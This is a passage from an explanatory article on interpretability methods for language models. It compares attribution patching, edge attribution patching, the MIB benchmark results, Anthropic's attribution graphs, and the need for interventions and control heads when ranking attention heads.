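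The compute savings matter most for smaller components, because there are far more of them. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, too many to patch one by one. A small model has few enough heads that patching each one is often practical. Attribution also reduces the compute for scoring only. Ablating 250 control sets on 400 held-out prompts still takes 100,000 forward passes, regardless of how the heads were chosen.

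### Heads that resemble brain activity

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching to test whether heads that resemble human brain activity also matter for a task. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the next one (here B), while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters did the same task with words instead of icons.

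The researchers computed each head's brain score by measuring how much its outputs differed between each pair of the eight patterns, then correlating these 28 differences with the corresponding differences in recordings from the front of the scalp. They computed its attribution score by scrambling the pattern in the prompt and estimating how much the head's average output from intact prompts would raise the probability of the correct answer. A third score measured how well the head's outputs represented the abstract pattern across languages and answer formats.

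In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution scores and exact patching effects had an ordinary correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads. The many heads with almost no effect probably account for the low rank correlation, as they can in a split-half test. Attribution was therefore adequate for choosing the top heads in this model, but its full ranking was less reliable.

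Brain scores and attribution scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across the models. The researchers then zeroed heads cumulatively in each ranking's order and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

| Ranking | Largest average loss beyond random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
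| Attribution patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing heads in order of attribution did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, and removing them in order of resemblance to brain activity did so in 15. Resemblance to brain activity is therefore a poor guide to which heads the models depend on most, although the brain-aligned heads had some relevance.

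Many of the brain-aligned heads attended mainly to the odd symbol out, where people also tended to look. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit this pattern reduced accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%.

The random sets matched the selected sets in size but not in layer, and Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls would help. The attribution ranking could favour sensitive layers in every model, so agreement across 17 models does not rule out a layer effect. The attribution scores came from open-ended questions and the ablations used multiple-choice questions, so the heads were not tested on the same prompts that selected them.

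### Signed paths between components

A ranking does not show which heads pass information to which others. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of each connection separately. For a connection from component u to a later component v,

effect ≈ (change in what u writes) · (gradient of M with respect to what v reads)

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 connections between heads in different layers, so testing each one with exact patching on 200 pairs would take more than 100 million runs. Attribution still needs only three passes per pair, plus the multiplications.

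The estimates also have signs, so they can reveal opposing effects. In the cancellation example, the head's total effect of 0.1 would put it near the bottom of a ranking, but edge scores would show its direct contribution of +2, its indirect contribution of −1.9, and the later components that produce the negative contribution. A researcher could then investigate those components as possible sources of self-repair.

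Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods of this kind. Each method ranks a model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replaces everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. With m as the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = [m(circuit) − m(everything replaced)] / [m(full model) − m(everything replaced)]

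One of the benchmark's two main scores is the average distance between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so a lower score is better. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
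| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients did best on average, although other methods came close. Exact patching did much worse than its approximations in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was so slow, and that the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. The second problem also applies to attribution. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also reports that integrated gradients finds faithful circuits even though its scores do not accurately approximate exact patching.

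The poor results for whole components do not show that attribution ranks heads badly. The benchmark counts a head as all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of whole heads quickly reaches the limit on connections. The benchmark also tests whether a circuit is sufficient when the rest of the model receives counterfactual activations. It does not test whether removing the top heads does more damage than removing similar heads.

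Later evaluations have used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains in circuit finding from combining several methods and from regularisation, which discourages overfitting. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in two of the benchmark's best methods with RelP, which uses different rules to pass importance backwards through the network. It reports that RelP works well for connections between large components in Llama 3.1, as well as for finer-grained ones.

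### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which connect learned features instead of heads. A feature is a direction that a separate network learns to extract from a model's activations, and it often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. Researchers train this network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. For a given prompt, the graph links the input tokens to the active features and then to the output, with extra nodes for the parts of the MLP outputs that the features don't reproduce.

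The researchers make the links additive by holding the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a sum of signed contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Suppose a "plural noun" feature at "keys" has an activation of 5, and a head gives "keys" 0.6 of its attention. If each unit the head copies adds 0.4 to a "plural verb" feature at the last position, the link through this head has a strength of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2.

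The graph includes what the head copies but treats the attention weight of 0.6 as fixed, so it does not explain why the head attends to "keys" and not to "cabinet". That may be the main question about an agreement head. The graph can also hide an individual head's contribution, since a link between two features can combine contributions from many heads.

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic addressed both problems later in 2025. They split each link by the heads that carry it, and split a head's match scores into contributions from pairs of features. The second split works because a match score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is approximately a sum of feature contributions. A large term for "verb expected" at the last position and "subject noun" at "keys" would help explain the head's attention to "keys". But softmax also depends on the other tokens' scores, so a complete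 explanation has to include why those tokens scored lower.

### Why attribution still needs interventions and control heads

An attribution score estimates the effect of an intervention, so a researcher should check the top heads by patching them and measuring the actual effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend working down the ranking in this way, which removes heads whose effects were overestimated. To look for heads that the ranking missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. They then compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that do not, which gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect at a chosen level of confidence.

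Exact patching still measures one head at a time, so it can miss redundant heads, as the gradient can. Control heads are also still needed, because even a perfectly accurate score does not show whether intervening on similar heads in the same layers would do as much damage.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used attribution to look for heads that drive spatial features in vision-language models. They computed attribution scores from the original input and again from the corrupted input, and found largely the same top heads, which makes a serious error from saturation less likely. One top head attended to the relevant parts of images for questions about "on top of" but not for unrelated questions, and the bottom-ranked heads did not attend to those parts. These comparisons support a claim about where the head attends.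 The interventions in the main text remove features rather than the ranked heads, so the ranking identifies candidate heads, but the interventions do not test whether spatial reasoning depends on them more than on other heads.

The table compares the three approaches, with costs for 1,024 heads and 200 pairs.

| | Differential score, ablation and controls | Activation patching | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
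| Question | Does the behaviour depend on these heads more than on comparable ones? | How does the answer change if a head acts as it did on another prompt? | Which heads or connections would patching probably identify? |
| Cost | 400 forward passes to score the heads, then one per held-out prompt for each selected or control set | About 205,000 forward passes to test every head | 400 forward and 200 backward passes |
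| Main assumptions | The score finds heads that matter, the controls are comparable, and the damage comes from the missing signal | The two prompts differ only in the property under study, and the mixed activations are close to natural ones | The prompts are well matched, and the effect is nearly a straight line between the two activations |
| Typical error | Misses necessary heads that act the same in both conditions, or mistakes unnatural activations for a loss of function | Misses redundant heads when noising and jointly necessary heads when denoising, or credits a head that only passes information on | Gives near-zero scores to heads with saturated or cancelling effects, and overestimates others |
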